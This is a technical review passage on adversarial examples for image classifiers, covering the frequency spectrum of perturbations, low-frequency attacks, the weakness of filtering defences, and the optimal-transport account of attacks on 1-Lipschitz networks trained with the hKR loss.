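Much of the early evidence came from CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images. Maiya and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. During a PGD attack, they computed how strongly the network's top score responded to each part of the perturbation, applied the cosine transform to the result, and averaged over the test images. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network responded mainly to high frequencies, and adversarial training moved the response to low ones. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, ordinary networks already responded mainly to low and middle frequencies, and adversarial training concentrated the response further.

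Image size might explain the difference between the datasets. A CIFAR-10 image 32 pixels wide can hold at most 16 cycles of light and dark from side to side, while an ImageNet image 224 pixels wide can hold 112. A pattern of 14 cycles is therefore close to the finest detail possible in CIFAR-10 but fairly coarse in ImageNet. To test this explanation, Maiya and colleagues shrank the larger images and repeated the measurement. They report similar behaviour, as they do for a second architecture and for L2 attacks, and conclude that the difference comes from the dataset itself.

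They also deleted frequencies during training and tested the networks on intact images. Deleting 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Networks trained on larger photographs seem to rely more on coarse structure, and their accuracy hardly fell when the highest quarter was missing.

Other measurements support the contrast between datasets but differ on ImageNet, so the exact location of the peak there remains uncertain. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that an ordinary vision transformer trained on ImageNet relies less on high frequencies than one trained on CIFAR-10, though it still relies heavily on middle ones. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) puts the peak for ordinary ImageNet networks at middle and high frequencies.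 *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that perturbation power rose towards the high end. However, it summed the power in each ring of frequencies, and outer rings contain more frequency components, so the total would rise even if the spectrum were flat.

Maiya and colleagues then adversarially trained networks on perturbations limited to a single frequency or band and attacked each network across the whole spectrum. The networks resisted attacks in the band they had trained on, and training on middle or high frequencies protected against a wider range than training on low ones. When the researchers mixed low and high frequencies in different proportions, more weight on the low ones generally made ImageNet and TinyImageNet networks more robust but less accurate on unaltered images. On ImageNet, however, robustness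 dropped steeply when the low-frequency weight reached 0.9. On CIFAR-10, increasing that weight raised robustness at first and then lowered it steeply, as one would expect if high frequencies matter more for that dataset.

In the frequency-limited L∞ attacks, the sign step turns a smooth wave into a pattern with only two values, and the sharp jumps between them add high frequencies. These perturbations are therefore not strictly confined to the intended band, as Maiya and colleagues acknowledge, but their L2 perturbations are.

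### Convolutional networks and transformers

Architecture also affects the spectrum, as the earlier experiments with small filters suggested. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) passed adversarial images through a filter that removes everything above a cut-off frequency, and raised the cut-off step by step. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of ordinary convolutional networks rose to about 40% as the images became sharper, then fell to 0% as the filter let through the finer parts of the perturbation. At low cut-offs, the networks classified filtered adversarial images about as accurately as filtered originals, so the coarse part of the perturbation did almost no harm.

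For vision transformers, by contrast, the gap between adversarial and original images was already 10 to 20 percentage points at low cut-offs and grew quickly from there. Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks use middle and high frequencies against convolutional networks and low and middle frequencies against transformers. They also combined the low frequencies of one image in an original-adversarial pair with the high frequencies of the other. Most of the damage came from middle and high frequencies for an ordinary ResNet-18 and from low and middle frequencies for an adversarially trained one.

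Earlier results on transformers are mixed. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) describes an attack that shifts the waves that make up an image instead of changing pixels directly. The attack distorted mainly high frequencies when it targeted a ResNet-50 and mainly low frequencies when it targeted the other networks tested. But *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021), which used the DeepFool attack, reports that fooling a transformer required changes across almost the whole spectrum, spread more widely than those needed to fool a ResNet-50. The two papers used different attacks, so their results may not be comparable.

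Yin and colleagues had warned that the statistics of a perturbation depend on how the attacker constructs it. For example, *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) presents an attack that searches through the compressed codes of an image generator. The generator's decoder turns changes in the code into smooth changes in the image, and the resulting perturbations are much lower in frequency than those of attacks that work on pixels. The average spectrum of the perturbations one method finds therefore can't rule out successful perturbations at other frequencies.

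### Low-frequency attacks

A direct way to test the high-frequency claim is to forbid high frequencies and see whether attacks still work. A short calculation suggests that they should. Suppose an attacker may use only a fraction $p$ of the waves. Under an L2 budget ε, the best small unrestricted step changes the score by about $\varepsilon\|g\|$, where $g$ is the input gradient. The best restricted step changes it by $\varepsilon\|g_S\|$, where $g_S$ is the part of the gradient made of permitted waves. If the gradient has a flat spectrum, then

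$$\|g_S\| = \sqrt{p}\,\|g\|.$$

An attacker who uses only a quarter of the waves keeps half of the effect and can restore the full effect by doubling the length of the perturbation. Doubling the length is a minor obstacle because ordinary networks fail under very small perturbations.

*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018), by Chuan Guo, Jared Frank and Kilian Weinberger, proposed restricting attacks to low frequencies to shorten the search. An attacker who can't see a network's gradient must try many directions, and the restriction leaves fewer to try. The paper also reports that random noise confined to low frequencies fooled the network far more often than ordinary random noise.

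Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested whether low frequencies themselves helped attacks or whether any smaller search space would have done the same. On ImageNet, they restricted perturbations to the same number of waves (18.3% of the total in one setting) from the low, middle or high part of the spectrum, or from randomly chosen parts. The low-frequency attack beat the other three restricted attacks throughout. But against an undefended network, an unrestricted attack worked even better, which fits the idea that such networks are vulnerable at many frequencies.

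The low-frequency attack often did better than the unrestricted one against defended networks. Sharma and colleagues tested the four best defences from a 2017 competition, each of which processed the image before passing it to adversarially trained networks. The winning defence used a network to remove noise, but low-frequency perturbations succeeded just as often with this step as without it. The defended networks were roughly as vulnerable to these perturbations as undefended ones.

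On CIFAR-10, restricting the attack only made it weaker, but the decline was gradual. These are the results for an adversarially trained network that errs on 12.9% of unaltered images:

| Share of waves allowed, lowest first | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|
| 100% | 54.6% |
| 56% | 48.1% |
| 25% | 46.4% |
| 6.3% | 37.0% |
| 1.6% | 26.5% |

Zhang and colleagues provide another counterexample. They attacked a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 without using its gradient, changing only one wavelet band at a time. Changes to aaa, the lowest-frequency band, succeeded on 95.5% of images, although this band had looked almost untouched in their measurements. Changes to daa, where they had measured the lowest similarity, succeeded on 63.7%.

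*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports a similar result for vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input. On 400 samples with ε = 8/255, PGD scored 79.0% and 95.5% on two measures of success when limited to low frequencies, and 82.3% and 94.8% when limited to high ones. *Frame the adversary* (2026) studies how the choice of transform affects an attack, instead of relying on a fixed choice between high and low frequencies.

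Low-frequency perturbations can be easier to see. At a budget of ε = 16/255, Sharma and colleagues found them visible, although people could still recognise the objects. Maiya and colleagues report that low-frequency perturbations were imperceptible on the larger datasets, where their usual budget was 4/255.

### Why filters don't solve the problem

If perturbations contained only high frequencies, removing fine detail before classification would be a good defence. Several researchers proposed JPEG compression for this purpose. JPEG divides an image into small blocks, represents each block as a sum of cosine waves, and stores the amplitudes of the finest waves with low precision or not at all.

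Suppose a filter $F$ keeps all low frequencies and deletes the rest. A perturbation $\delta$ that contains only low frequencies then passes through unchanged:

$$f(F(x+\delta)) = f(Fx+\delta).$$

A filter that removes high frequencies forms a new classifier together with the network, and an attacker can search for low-frequency perturbations that fool this classifier. JPEG compression is not exactly such a filter, but the same reasoning applies. Yin and colleagues found that an ordinary network was not robust at any frequency, except perhaps the very lowest, so they argue that we should not expect any method based on removing high frequencies to withstand a determined attacker.

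Chen and colleagues conclude more hopefully that filtering can effectively reduce the vulnerability of convolutional networks. But they made the perturbations for the unfiltered networks and filtered them afterwards. An attacker who knew about the filter would spend the whole perturbation budget on frequencies that the filter keeps. Even without such an attacker, the best accuracy on adversarial images was only about 40%.

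### The same spectrum can mean different things

The spatial frequency of a change to an image does not determine whether the change matters to the image's class. Two pen strokes that close the open side of a handwritten 3 turn it into an 8, and their sharp edges contain plenty of high-frequency energy. A faint, even tint over a photograph of a car has the lowest possible frequency, but it has no bearing on whether the picture shows a car.

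A spectrum also leaves out most of what makes a picture recognisable. The Fourier transform gives each wave a strength and a phase, which sets where the wave's crests fall, but the spectrum keeps only the strengths. If we scramble the phases of a photograph, its spectrum stays the same, but we see a cloudy texture instead of objects.

Yin and colleagues encountered this difference when they tried to make networks robust to fog. They created random noise with the same average strength as simulated fog at every frequency, and trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with this noise added. Its accuracy in the heaviest fog was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for a network trained without the noise.

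Fine detail can also carry information about the class. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet images with the low frequencies removed. Accuracy reached about 50%, although people could see almost nothing in the images. This is better evidence of what fine detail contains than the chance-level score of Wang and colleagues' high-frequency network, because they tested that network on intact images.

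Shao and colleagues tested whether the frequencies a network uses explain its robustness. They began with ImageNet networks that an earlier study had made more robust by training them to match recordings of human brain activity. Across these and several comparison networks, robustness rose with the share of perturbation power between 28 and 56 cycles per image, a band that people rely on to recognise objects. The rank correlation was 0.98 for this band and 0.87 for frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image.

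Shao and colleagues then trained new networks to prefer these bands by scrambling the phases of all other frequencies in 30% or 50% of the training images. The spectra of the perturbations shifted as intended, but networks that relied more on the human band became less robust. A preference for low frequencies brought only modest gains in robustness, even though it shifted the spectrum much further than training on brain activity had. Encouraging both preferences at once also reduced robustness. Shao and colleagues suggest that their method taught the networks which frequencies to use, but not which features to use within them. The intervention therefore did not support the explanation suggested by the earlier correlation of 0.98.

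### The local account without high frequencies

The local account doesn't depend on the claim about frequency. Its central idea is that a network changes its decision although nothing relevant to the class has changed, and both coarse and fine patterns can cause this. The sensitivity maps give unusually clear evidence for this idea. The added stripes are not derived from any class, image or gradient, yet some of them cut the accuracy of an ImageNet network from 76% to below 30%, and stronger ones cut it to below 10% while people could still recognise the objects. This shows that ordinary networks respond to patterns unrelated to the class, but the stripes are much larger than a typical adversarial perturbation, so they don't explain why tiny changes are enough.

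Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that many small changes add up also still holds, because it only requires the patterns to be faint in natural images, whatever their frequency. On CIFAR-10 the faint patterns are usually fine detail, and the ordinary network is hardest to disturb at the lowest frequencies, where images vary most. On larger photographs, networks may respond less to the finest detail, which would shift the most effective attacks towards middle frequencies.

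Adversarial training alone makes perturbations coarse, with no transport loss involved, so a coarse perturbation doesn't favour the transport account over the local one. Yin and colleagues suggest that the gradients of adversarially trained networks look meaningful to people because they are low in frequency. If this is right, a smooth saliency map or an attack that resembles a change of shape could look meaningful partly because it is smooth, regardless of the direction the perturbation takes between the classes.

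## The transport account: why an attack can follow an optimal transport path

The transport account's main claim is that the gradient of a suitably trained network lies along the line between an image and its partner, which a frequency spectrum cannot directly test. The claim is surprising at first, because training never pairs images and only adjusts a score. The connection comes from a duality theorem, which shows that moving one class onto the other over the least average distance is the same problem as finding the 1-Lipschitz score whose averages on the two classes differ most.

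### A pairing problem and a scoring problem

Let $P_+$ be the distribution of images in the positive class and $P_-$ the distribution in the negative class. The Wasserstein-1 distance between them is the average distance that images move under the cheapest transport plan:

$$W_1(P_+,P_-) = \min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim\pi}\,\|x-z\|.$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over all plans that start from $P_+$ and end at $P_-$, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the L2 norm. This is the primal form of the problem. The dual form contains no pairs at all:

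$$W_1(P_+,P_-) = \max_{f \text{ 1-Lipschitz}}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_+}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_-}[f(z)].$$

Half of the theorem takes one line. The difference between the two averages equals the average of $f(x)-f(z)$ over the pairs of any plan, and a 1-Lipschitz score can't drop by more than the distance between two points, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_+}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{P_-}[f] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f(x)-f(z)] \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\|x-z\|.$$

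Every score therefore gives a lower bound on the cost of every plan. Kantorovich and Rubinstein proved the harder result that the best score's bound equals the cost of the best plan. *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?* (Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev, 2022) starts from a more general dual with two functions, $f$ and $g$, that must satisfy $f(x)+g(z)\le\|x-z\|$. When the cost is plain distance, setting $g=-f$ does not change the dual's optimal value.

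In the sand analogy, $f$ is a haulier's price list. The haulier charges $f(x)$ to collect a load at $x$ and refunds $f(z)$ on delivering it to $z$, so the trip costs the customer $f(x) - f(z)$. As long as no trip costs more than its distance, customers have no reason to move the sand themselves. The most the haulier can earn under this limit equals the least work needed to move all the sand.

In the earlier example, class A has points at (0, 0) and (4, 3), and class B has points at (4, 0) and (4, 8). The optimal plan has an average distance of 4.5. If the points of A get the scores 3 and 1, and the points of B get −1 and −4, the class averages are 2 and −2.5. These also differ by 4.5, so both the plan and the score are optimal.

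| From A to B | Distance | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (4, 0), partners | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 3) to (4, 8), partners | 5 | 5 |
| (4, 3) to (4, 0) | 3 | 2 |
| (0, 0) to (4, 8) | 8.9 | 7 |

Between partners, the score drops by exactly the distance. This is true of every optimal score and plan. At the optimum, the average of $\|x-z\|-(f(x)-f(z))$ over the plan's pairs is zero. Since this quantity is never negative, it must be zero for almost every pair, which means that

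$$f(x)-f(z) = \|x-z\|.$$

*A stable deep adversarial learning approach for geological facies generation* (2023) contains a short proof of this kind, and the rest of the transport account depends on the equality.

The optimal score is called a Kantorovich potential. It tends to be high on one class and low on the other, so it can act as a classifier once we choose its zero point. Adding a constant to $f$ changes neither its slopes nor the difference between its two class averages. Serrurier and colleagues (2021) subtract the midpoint of those averages from $f$ and classify each input by the sign of the result.

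### Why the pure dual classifies poorly

Serrurier and colleagues tried this classifier on two moons, a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents that a curved line can easily separate. The scores of the two crescents overlapped, and accuracy was poor, though better than chance. The dual objective rewards a large average difference in score, regardless of how much the scores overlap.

Six points on a line are enough to reproduce the problem:

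```
position:  1  2  3  4  5  6
class:     +  +  -  +  -  -
```

Moving 1 to 3, 2 to 5 and 4 to 6 gives an average distance of 7/3. The score $f(x)=c-x$ also separates the class averages by 7/3, so both the transport plan and the score are optimal. Any optimal score must fall by the full distance of each move, and the three moves together cover the interval from 1 to 6, so every optimal score is a straight line with slope −1 on that interval. Such a score assigns everything to the left of some threshold to the positive class, and no threshold classifies both 3 and 4 correctly. A 1-Lipschitz score of +0.5 on the positive points and −0.5 on the negative ones would classify all six correctly, but it separates the averages by only 1.

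Longer rows raise the error rate. If we replace the single alternation in the middle with a hundred, the best threshold misclassifies 100 of 204 points. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) prove more generally that, for any error rate below one half, there are two classes that don't overlap but for which every optimal dual score errs more often than that.

Béthune and colleagues also explain what the pure dual is useful for. If a 1-Lipschitz function gives an image the score $f(x)$, no perturbation shorter than $|f(x)|$ can change the decision. The dual objective maximises the average of this guaranteed distance, counted as negative for misclassified images. Training on it can therefore increase the guaranteed distance for some images by misclassifying others.

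### The margin term

The hKR loss adds a penalty for images that are on the wrong side of zero or too close to it:

$$\mathcal{L}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_-}[f(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_+}[f(x)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\max(0,\; m - y f(x))\big].$$

The first two terms are the dual objective with its sign reversed, because training minimises the loss. In the third term, $x$ is an image from either class, and $y$ is its label, +1 or −1. The penalty is zero when the image's score is on the correct side of zero by at least the margin $m>0$, and $\lambda\ge 0$ sets the weight of the penalty. The minimum is over 1-Lipschitz functions. A network is 1-Lipschitz if none of its layers increases the distance between two inputs.

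On the six points, let $m=0.4$. To label points 3 and 4 correctly, the score has to rise between them. Raising the score at 4, 5 and 6 by a small amount $h$ relative to the other three reduces the gap between the class averages by $h/3$ and the penalty by $\lambda h/6$. The reduction in the penalty is larger only if $\lambda$ is greater than 2. Below that value, the minimiser is still the straight line, which misclassifies at least one point. Above it, the six scores are 1.6, 0.6, −0.4, 0.4, −0.6 and −1.6, which classify every point correctly, and the class averages differ by 1.73 instead of 2.33.

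The added penalty could have broken the link with transport. Serrurier and colleagues prove that it doesn't, but it does change the transport problem. With $n$ images in each class, the new plan minimises

$$\sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij}\,\big(\|x_i-z_j\| - 2m\big) + 2m,$$

where each row and column sum may now be anything from $1/n$ to $(1+\lambda/2)/n$. (Their theorem has the opposite sign on the terms that count mass, but this version follows from the loss and agrees with the one in their later proof.) An image may therefore count more than once. Serrurier and colleagues explain that the change gives more weight to the closest pairs, which are the hardest to classify.

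In the six-point example, positions 1 to 3 hold two positive points and one negative, while positions 4 to 6 hold one positive and two negative. An ordinary plan must send one of the positive points from the left group to the right group. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 2, the relaxed plan pairs both 1 and 2 with 3, and pairs 4 with both 5 and 6, so no point has to cross between groups. Every move on the line still goes to the right, but in more dimensions the relaxation can also change the direction of a move. If an ordinary plan sends a whale to a distant group of turtles only because the nearby turtles already have partners, the relaxed plan may pair it with a nearby turtle instead.

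The word "global" therefore needs qualifying, because the relaxed plan is an ordinary optimal plan between reweighted versions of the two classes. A larger $\lambda$ allows more reweighting. If some pure dual score gives every image a margin of $m$, minimizing the hKR loss selects such a score, and the original plan remains optimal. This happens in the example with classes A and B for any margin up to 1. If no such score exists, an image's partner under the hKR loss may differ from its partner under the original plan.

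### From the pairing to the gradient

Serrurier et al. (2022) prove in Proposition 1 that the gradient of an exact minimiser at an image points along the line to that image's partner. Let $f$ be the minimiser, $x$ a positive image and $z$ its partner in the relaxed plan that belongs to the loss. Write $D$ for the distance between them and $v=(z-x)/D$ for the direction from $x$ to $z$. For the same reason as before, $f$ falls by exactly $D$ from $x$ to $z$, so $f(z)=f(x)-D$.

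The score must fall at a constant rate on the way. After a walk of length $t$ from $x$ towards $z$, the 1-Lipschitz limit allows a drop of at most $t$, so $f(x+tv)\ge f(x)-t$. The remaining distance to $z$ is $D-t$, and the score can't drop by more than that either, so $f(x+tv)\le f(z)+D-t = f(x)-t$. The two bounds coincide:

$$f(x+tv) = f(x)-t \qquad \text{for } 0\le t\le D.$$

The slope in the direction $v$ is therefore −1. If $f$ has a gradient at $x$, this means $\nabla f(x)\cdot v=-1$. The gradient of a 1-Lipschitz function is never longer than 1, and $v$ has length 1, so the product can reach −1 only if the gradient has length exactly 1 and points directly away from $z$:

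$$\nabla f(x) = -v = \frac{x-z}{\|x-z\|}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad z = x-\|x-z\|\,\nabla f(x).$$

For a negative image, the partner lies in the direction of the gradient, so the last sign changes. The proof doesn't assume that the classification is correct, so the result also holds for the pure dual.

Korotin and colleagues describe the geometry with transport rays. A transport ray is a straight segment along which the score falls at the full rate of 1, and which can't be extended without losing this property. Two rays can meet only at their ends. At every point inside a ray, the score has a gradient that points along the ray.

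However, the gradient may not exist at the ends of a ray, and images can lie at those ends. Korotin and colleagues give an example with one class at 0 and the other at 1. The score $-\max(0,x)$ is optimal, but it is flat to the left of 0 and falls to the right, so it has no gradient at 0, where the first class lies. This problem does not arise if each class is spread smoothly over image space, because a 1-Lipschitz function has a gradient at almost every point. But a training set is finite, and for its images the theorem fixes only the slope towards the partner. The two classes must also be separate, because an image that belongs to both can be its own partner, which leaves no direction to follow.

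### From the gradient to the nearest attack

The next result, Proposition 2, concerns the decision boundary. Suppose that $f$ classifies both $x$ and its partner correctly, so $f(x)\ge 0$ and $f(z)\le 0$. Since $f(z)=f(x)-D$, the score at $x$ is at most $D$. A walk of length $f(x)$ towards the partner therefore ends at or before $z$, and the score there is $f(x)-f(x)=0$. Because the gradient points away from $z$, this boundary point is

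$$x_\delta = x - f(x)\,\nabla f(x).$$

The formula also works for negative images, because their negative scores reverse the direction of the step. Serrurier and colleagues reach the same result by continuity and contradiction, but it follows directly from the score's constant rate of fall.

No shorter attack exists (Corollary 1). For any point $w$ on the boundary, the 1-Lipschitz limit gives

$$\|x-w\| \ge |f(x)-f(w)| = |f(x)|,$$

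and $x_\delta$ is exactly that far away. It is also the only nearest point. If another boundary point were equally close, the score would have to fall at the full rate in its direction too, but a function with a gradient at $x$ can fall at full rate in only one direction.

The attack follows the path to the partner because both require the function to fall as steeply as a 1-Lipschitz function can. PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack cannot find a shorter perturbation than this single gradient step. DeepFool's tangent approximation is exact along the ray.

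In the example with classes A and B, the point (4, 3) has a score of 1 and is paired with (4, 8). If the score has a gradient at (4, 3), the nearest boundary point is (4, 4), straight up. The nearest member of class B is straight down, at (4, 0), and a classifier that compared distances to the nearest example of each class would put the boundary at (4, 1.5). The direction of the attack, like the pairing, depends on the rest of the data.

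We can also tell what an attack should look like. The boundary point lies on the straight line between two images, so

$$x_\delta = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha z, \qquad \alpha = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|x-z\|}.$$

This is a cross-fade from one picture to another. An attack on a picture of a whale would fade the whale slightly and add a faint turtle, and the perturbation would be a scaled-down copy of the difference between the two pictures. A straight path in pixel space changes only the brightness of each pixel, so the whale's shape would not gradually turn into a turtle's. If the partner picture has a different background, the perturbation would also change the background.

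Serrurier and colleagues call the result a counterfactual explanation, a changed version of an input that shows what would have had to differ for another decision. Following earlier work, they define counterfactuals by optimal transport, and they note that the pairing minimises the change on average, not for each image. It is less clear that a cross-fade explains a decision well, because the boundary point may not look like a natural image of either class, and the difference between two photographs includes much that is unrelated to their labels.

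All of this holds for the L2 norm. The sign step that suits an L∞ budget usually leaves the transport ray, so an L∞ attack on a perfect minimiser may look noisier than the path to the partner without contradicting the theory.

### The gradient fixes the ray but not the partner

Put the positive class at 1 and 5 and the negative class at −1 and −5. There are two ways to pair them:

| Pairing | Distances | Average |
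|---|---|---|
| 1 with −1, 5 with −5 | 2 and 10 | 6 |
| 1 with −5, 5 with −1 | 6 and 6 | 6 |

Both plans are optimal, as is any mixture of the two. The score $f(x)=x$ is also optimal, since the class averages are 3 and −3. It gives every point a margin of at least 1, so it also minimises the hKR loss for any $m$ up to 1. Its gradient is 1 everywhere, so an attack on the point at 5 moves left and reaches the boundary at 0, but the gradient is the same whether the point's partner is −1 or −5. The boundary is five-sixths of the way to −1 and halfway to −5.

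Among a finite number of photographs, two possible partners are unlikely to lie on exactly the same line, because image space has so many dimensions. If the classes are spread smoothly over space, however, a ray typically contains many possible partners, and an optimal plan can often match them in more than one way. In either case, the gradient doesn't give the length of the path to the partner. In Proposition 1, this length is an unknown number $t$, and Serrurier and colleagues can say only that it is at least $|f(x)|$.

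The 2021 paper estimated the partner by doubling the attack, $x-2f(x)\nabla f(x)$, and described the boundary point as halfway along the path. This is exact only when the two partners have equal and opposite scores, which the loss does not require. For a margin of 0.5, the score $f(x)=x+0.5$ is also a minimiser on the four points. Its boundary is at −0.5, and doubling the attack on 1 gives −2, where there is no data. Even with the score $f(x)=x$, doubling the attack on 5 recovers its partner under one optimal plan but not the other.

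### How large the margin may be

Proposition 2 needs both partners to be on the correct side of the boundary. To ensure this, the 2022 paper requires the two classes to be separate, with "minimal distance" ε between them, and the margin $m$ to be less than 2ε. Here ε is a property of the data, not an attacker's budget. Two points are enough to test the condition.

Place one image of each class a distance $d$ apart. Let the positive image have score $a$ and the negative image have score $-b$, so that both are correct when $a$ and $b$ are positive. The loss is

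$$-(a+b) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\big[\max(0,m-a)+\max(0,m-b)\big],$$

and the 1-Lipschitz limit requires $a+b\le d$. Raising either number lowers the loss, so every minimiser has $a+b=d$, and the only remaining choice is how to split $d$ between them. If $m$ is at most $d/2$, both images can reach the margin, and any split in which they do is optimal. If $m$ is larger, they can't both reach it. The total penalty is then the same for every split in which neither $a$ nor $b$ exceeds $m$, and all of these splits are optimal. For $d=1$ and any $\lambda>0$, this gives:

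| Margin $m$ | Scores $a$ that minimise the loss | Are both images always correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 | yes |
| 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.75 | yes |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | no |
| 1.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 | no |

Perfect accuracy is guaranteed only if the margin $m$ is less than $d$. With a margin of 1.5, a minimiser may give the positive image a score of −0.5 and the negative image −1.5, which puts both in the negative class with no boundary between them. The condition in the 2022 paper, read literally, still allows this margin, because the minimal distance here is 1 and the condition then permits any margin below 2.

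The 2021 theorem uses ε differently. It assumes that the classes are more than 2ε apart, and it allows slopes of up to 1/ε with a margin of 1. Multiplying the score by ε gives a 1-Lipschitz function with a margin of ε, which is less than half the distance between the classes. If ε means half that distance in the later paper, the condition $m<2\varepsilon$ becomes $m<d$, the same limit as in the two-point case. The definition of ε most likely changed between the papers while the formula stayed the same.

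The problem with the 2021 theorem is more serious. Under it, the penalty should be zero for every $\lambda\ge 0$, but when $\lambda=0$ the loss is the pure dual, which fails on two moons in the same paper. The six points are also a counterexample for any $\lambda$ below 2, because the classes there are 1 apart and the margin is only 0.4. The proof assumes that the relaxed plan never uses extra mass because each extra move adds more to the total than it removes. But a few short extra moves can replace a long one, as the two groups of three showed.

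A corrected condition needs a margin smaller than the distance between the classes and a large enough $\lambda$. For a finite training set, some finite $\lambda$ always suffices. With such a margin, a misclassified image's score can be raised without pushing any correctly scored image of the other class inside its margin, and the reduction in the penalty outweighs any loss in the dual terms when $\lambda$ is large enough.

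These corrections don't undermine the main argument. The proof of Proposition 2 uses only the signs of the scores at $x$ and $z$, so it applies to each correctly classified pair even when the classifier errs elsewhere. This pair-by-pair version is more useful because real networks make errors.

### More than two classes

The propositions cover a single score and two classes. For ten classes, Serrurier and colleagues train ten 1-Lipschitz scores, each separating one class from all the others, and choose the class with the highest score. Each score has its own transport problem, between one class and a mixture of the other nine.

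An attack that turns a whale into a turtle must make the turtle score overtake the whale score. Each score can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, so the difference $f_{\text{whale}}-f_{\text{turtle}}$ can change by at most 2, and the attack must cover at least half the initial difference. An attack can be that short only if one score falls and the other rises at the full rate in the same direction. Otherwise the best direction is a compromise between the two scores' gradients, and it need not follow a transport ray of either score. For more than two classes, the transport account is at best an approximation to what has been proved for two.

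### Which parts are special to transport

The 1-Lipschitz limit alone does not make attacks follow a transport path. Béthune and colleagues point out that dividing an ordinary network's score by its Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which the score can change, makes the network 1-Lipschitz without changing its decisions or its adversarial examples. But the slope of the rescaled score is usually below 1. Korotin and colleagues note that the function $x/2$, for example, has no transport rays. The loss therefore also has to push the slope up to 1.

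A function can also have a slope of 1 without coming from transport. One example is a signed distance function, which gives each point its distance to a chosen boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. It is 1-Lipschitz, and $x-f(x)\nabla f(x)$ is the nearest boundary point wherever the gradient exists. Béthune and colleagues prove that the signed distance to the Bayes classifier's boundary gives the largest robustness guarantees possible without losing accuracy. An attacker can fool that classifier with a single step, and the proof doesn't require any pairing between classes.

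The hKR loss can itself produce a signed distance function. Coiffier and Béthune (2024), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields*, use it to represent three-dimensional shapes, with points inside and outside a shape as the two classes. If no data lie within $m$ of the surface, data fill the rest of the space, and the penalty is required to be exactly zero, then the minimiser equals the signed distance everywhere further than $m$ from the surface and differs from it by at most $2m$ closer in. They note that in practice this requires a large $\lambda$. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) contains a similar theorem for detecting unusual inputs. In these cases, the data determine the boundary to within a thin shell, and every attack moves the input to the nearest part of it. Photographs occupy little of image space, so the loss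 has far more influence on where their boundary runs.

Korotin and colleagues prove a kind of converse. If a 1-Lipschitz function has transport rays, and you move each point of any starting distribution some distance down its ray, then the function is a Kantorovich potential between the old and new distributions, and the moves form an optimal plan. So if a network's gradients have length 1 and attacks on it reach the boundary in one step, those attacks follow an optimal transport path between some pair of distributions. These need not be the two classes the network was trained on, and training on a finite set of images with an imperfect optimiser doesn't guarantee that they are.

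## Experiments on networks trained with the transport loss

The theorems describe a function that is 1-Lipschitz everywhere and has a slope of exactly 1 along every transport ray. Training only approximates such a function. Serrurier and colleagues design their networks' layers to come close to both properties and rely on the hKR loss for the rest.

### Building a 1-Lipschitz network

A network is 1-Lipschitz if every layer is 1-Lipschitz. A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest singular value of $W$, which is the greatest factor by which $W$ lengthens any vector. Spectral normalisation divides $W$ by that value.

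This keeps the network from being too steep, but it can still be too flat. If each of ten layers halves the length of a gradient, only a thousandth of it is left at the end, whereas the theory needs gradients of length 1. Björck orthogonalisation fixes this by pushing all the singular values of a matrix towards 1. It repeats the step

$$W \leftarrow W\left(I + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(I - W^\top W\right)\right),$$

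which turns a singular value $\sigma$ into $\sigma(3-\sigma^2)/2$. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. Serrurier and colleagues take 15 steps.

The nonlinear functions between the layers also affect the gradient. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, which blocks the gradient through them. GroupSort instead sorts the values within small groups. With groups of two, (3, −1) becomes (−1, 3). Sorting only reorders the values, so the gradient keeps its length.

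These networks depart from the theory in two ways. First, a layer that turns three colour channels into 128 can't preserve the length of every gradient, because backpropagation maps the 128 channels back to three and may lose part of the gradient. Second, a 3 × 3 convolution uses each pixel up to nine times, so normalising the filter isn't enough. Also dividing by 3 would guarantee that the layer is 1-Lipschitz. Serrurier and colleagues divide by an average instead, which is 2.98 for an image 128 pixels wide but only 2.5 for the 4 × 4 grids deep in the network. They acknowledge that this isn't a strict bound but say it works very well in practice. They therefore haven't ruled out that a layer on a 4 × 4 grid stretches distances by up to 20%. This weakens the guarantee that no perturbation shorter than $|f(x)|$ can succeed, but it doesn't affect the results of actual attacks.

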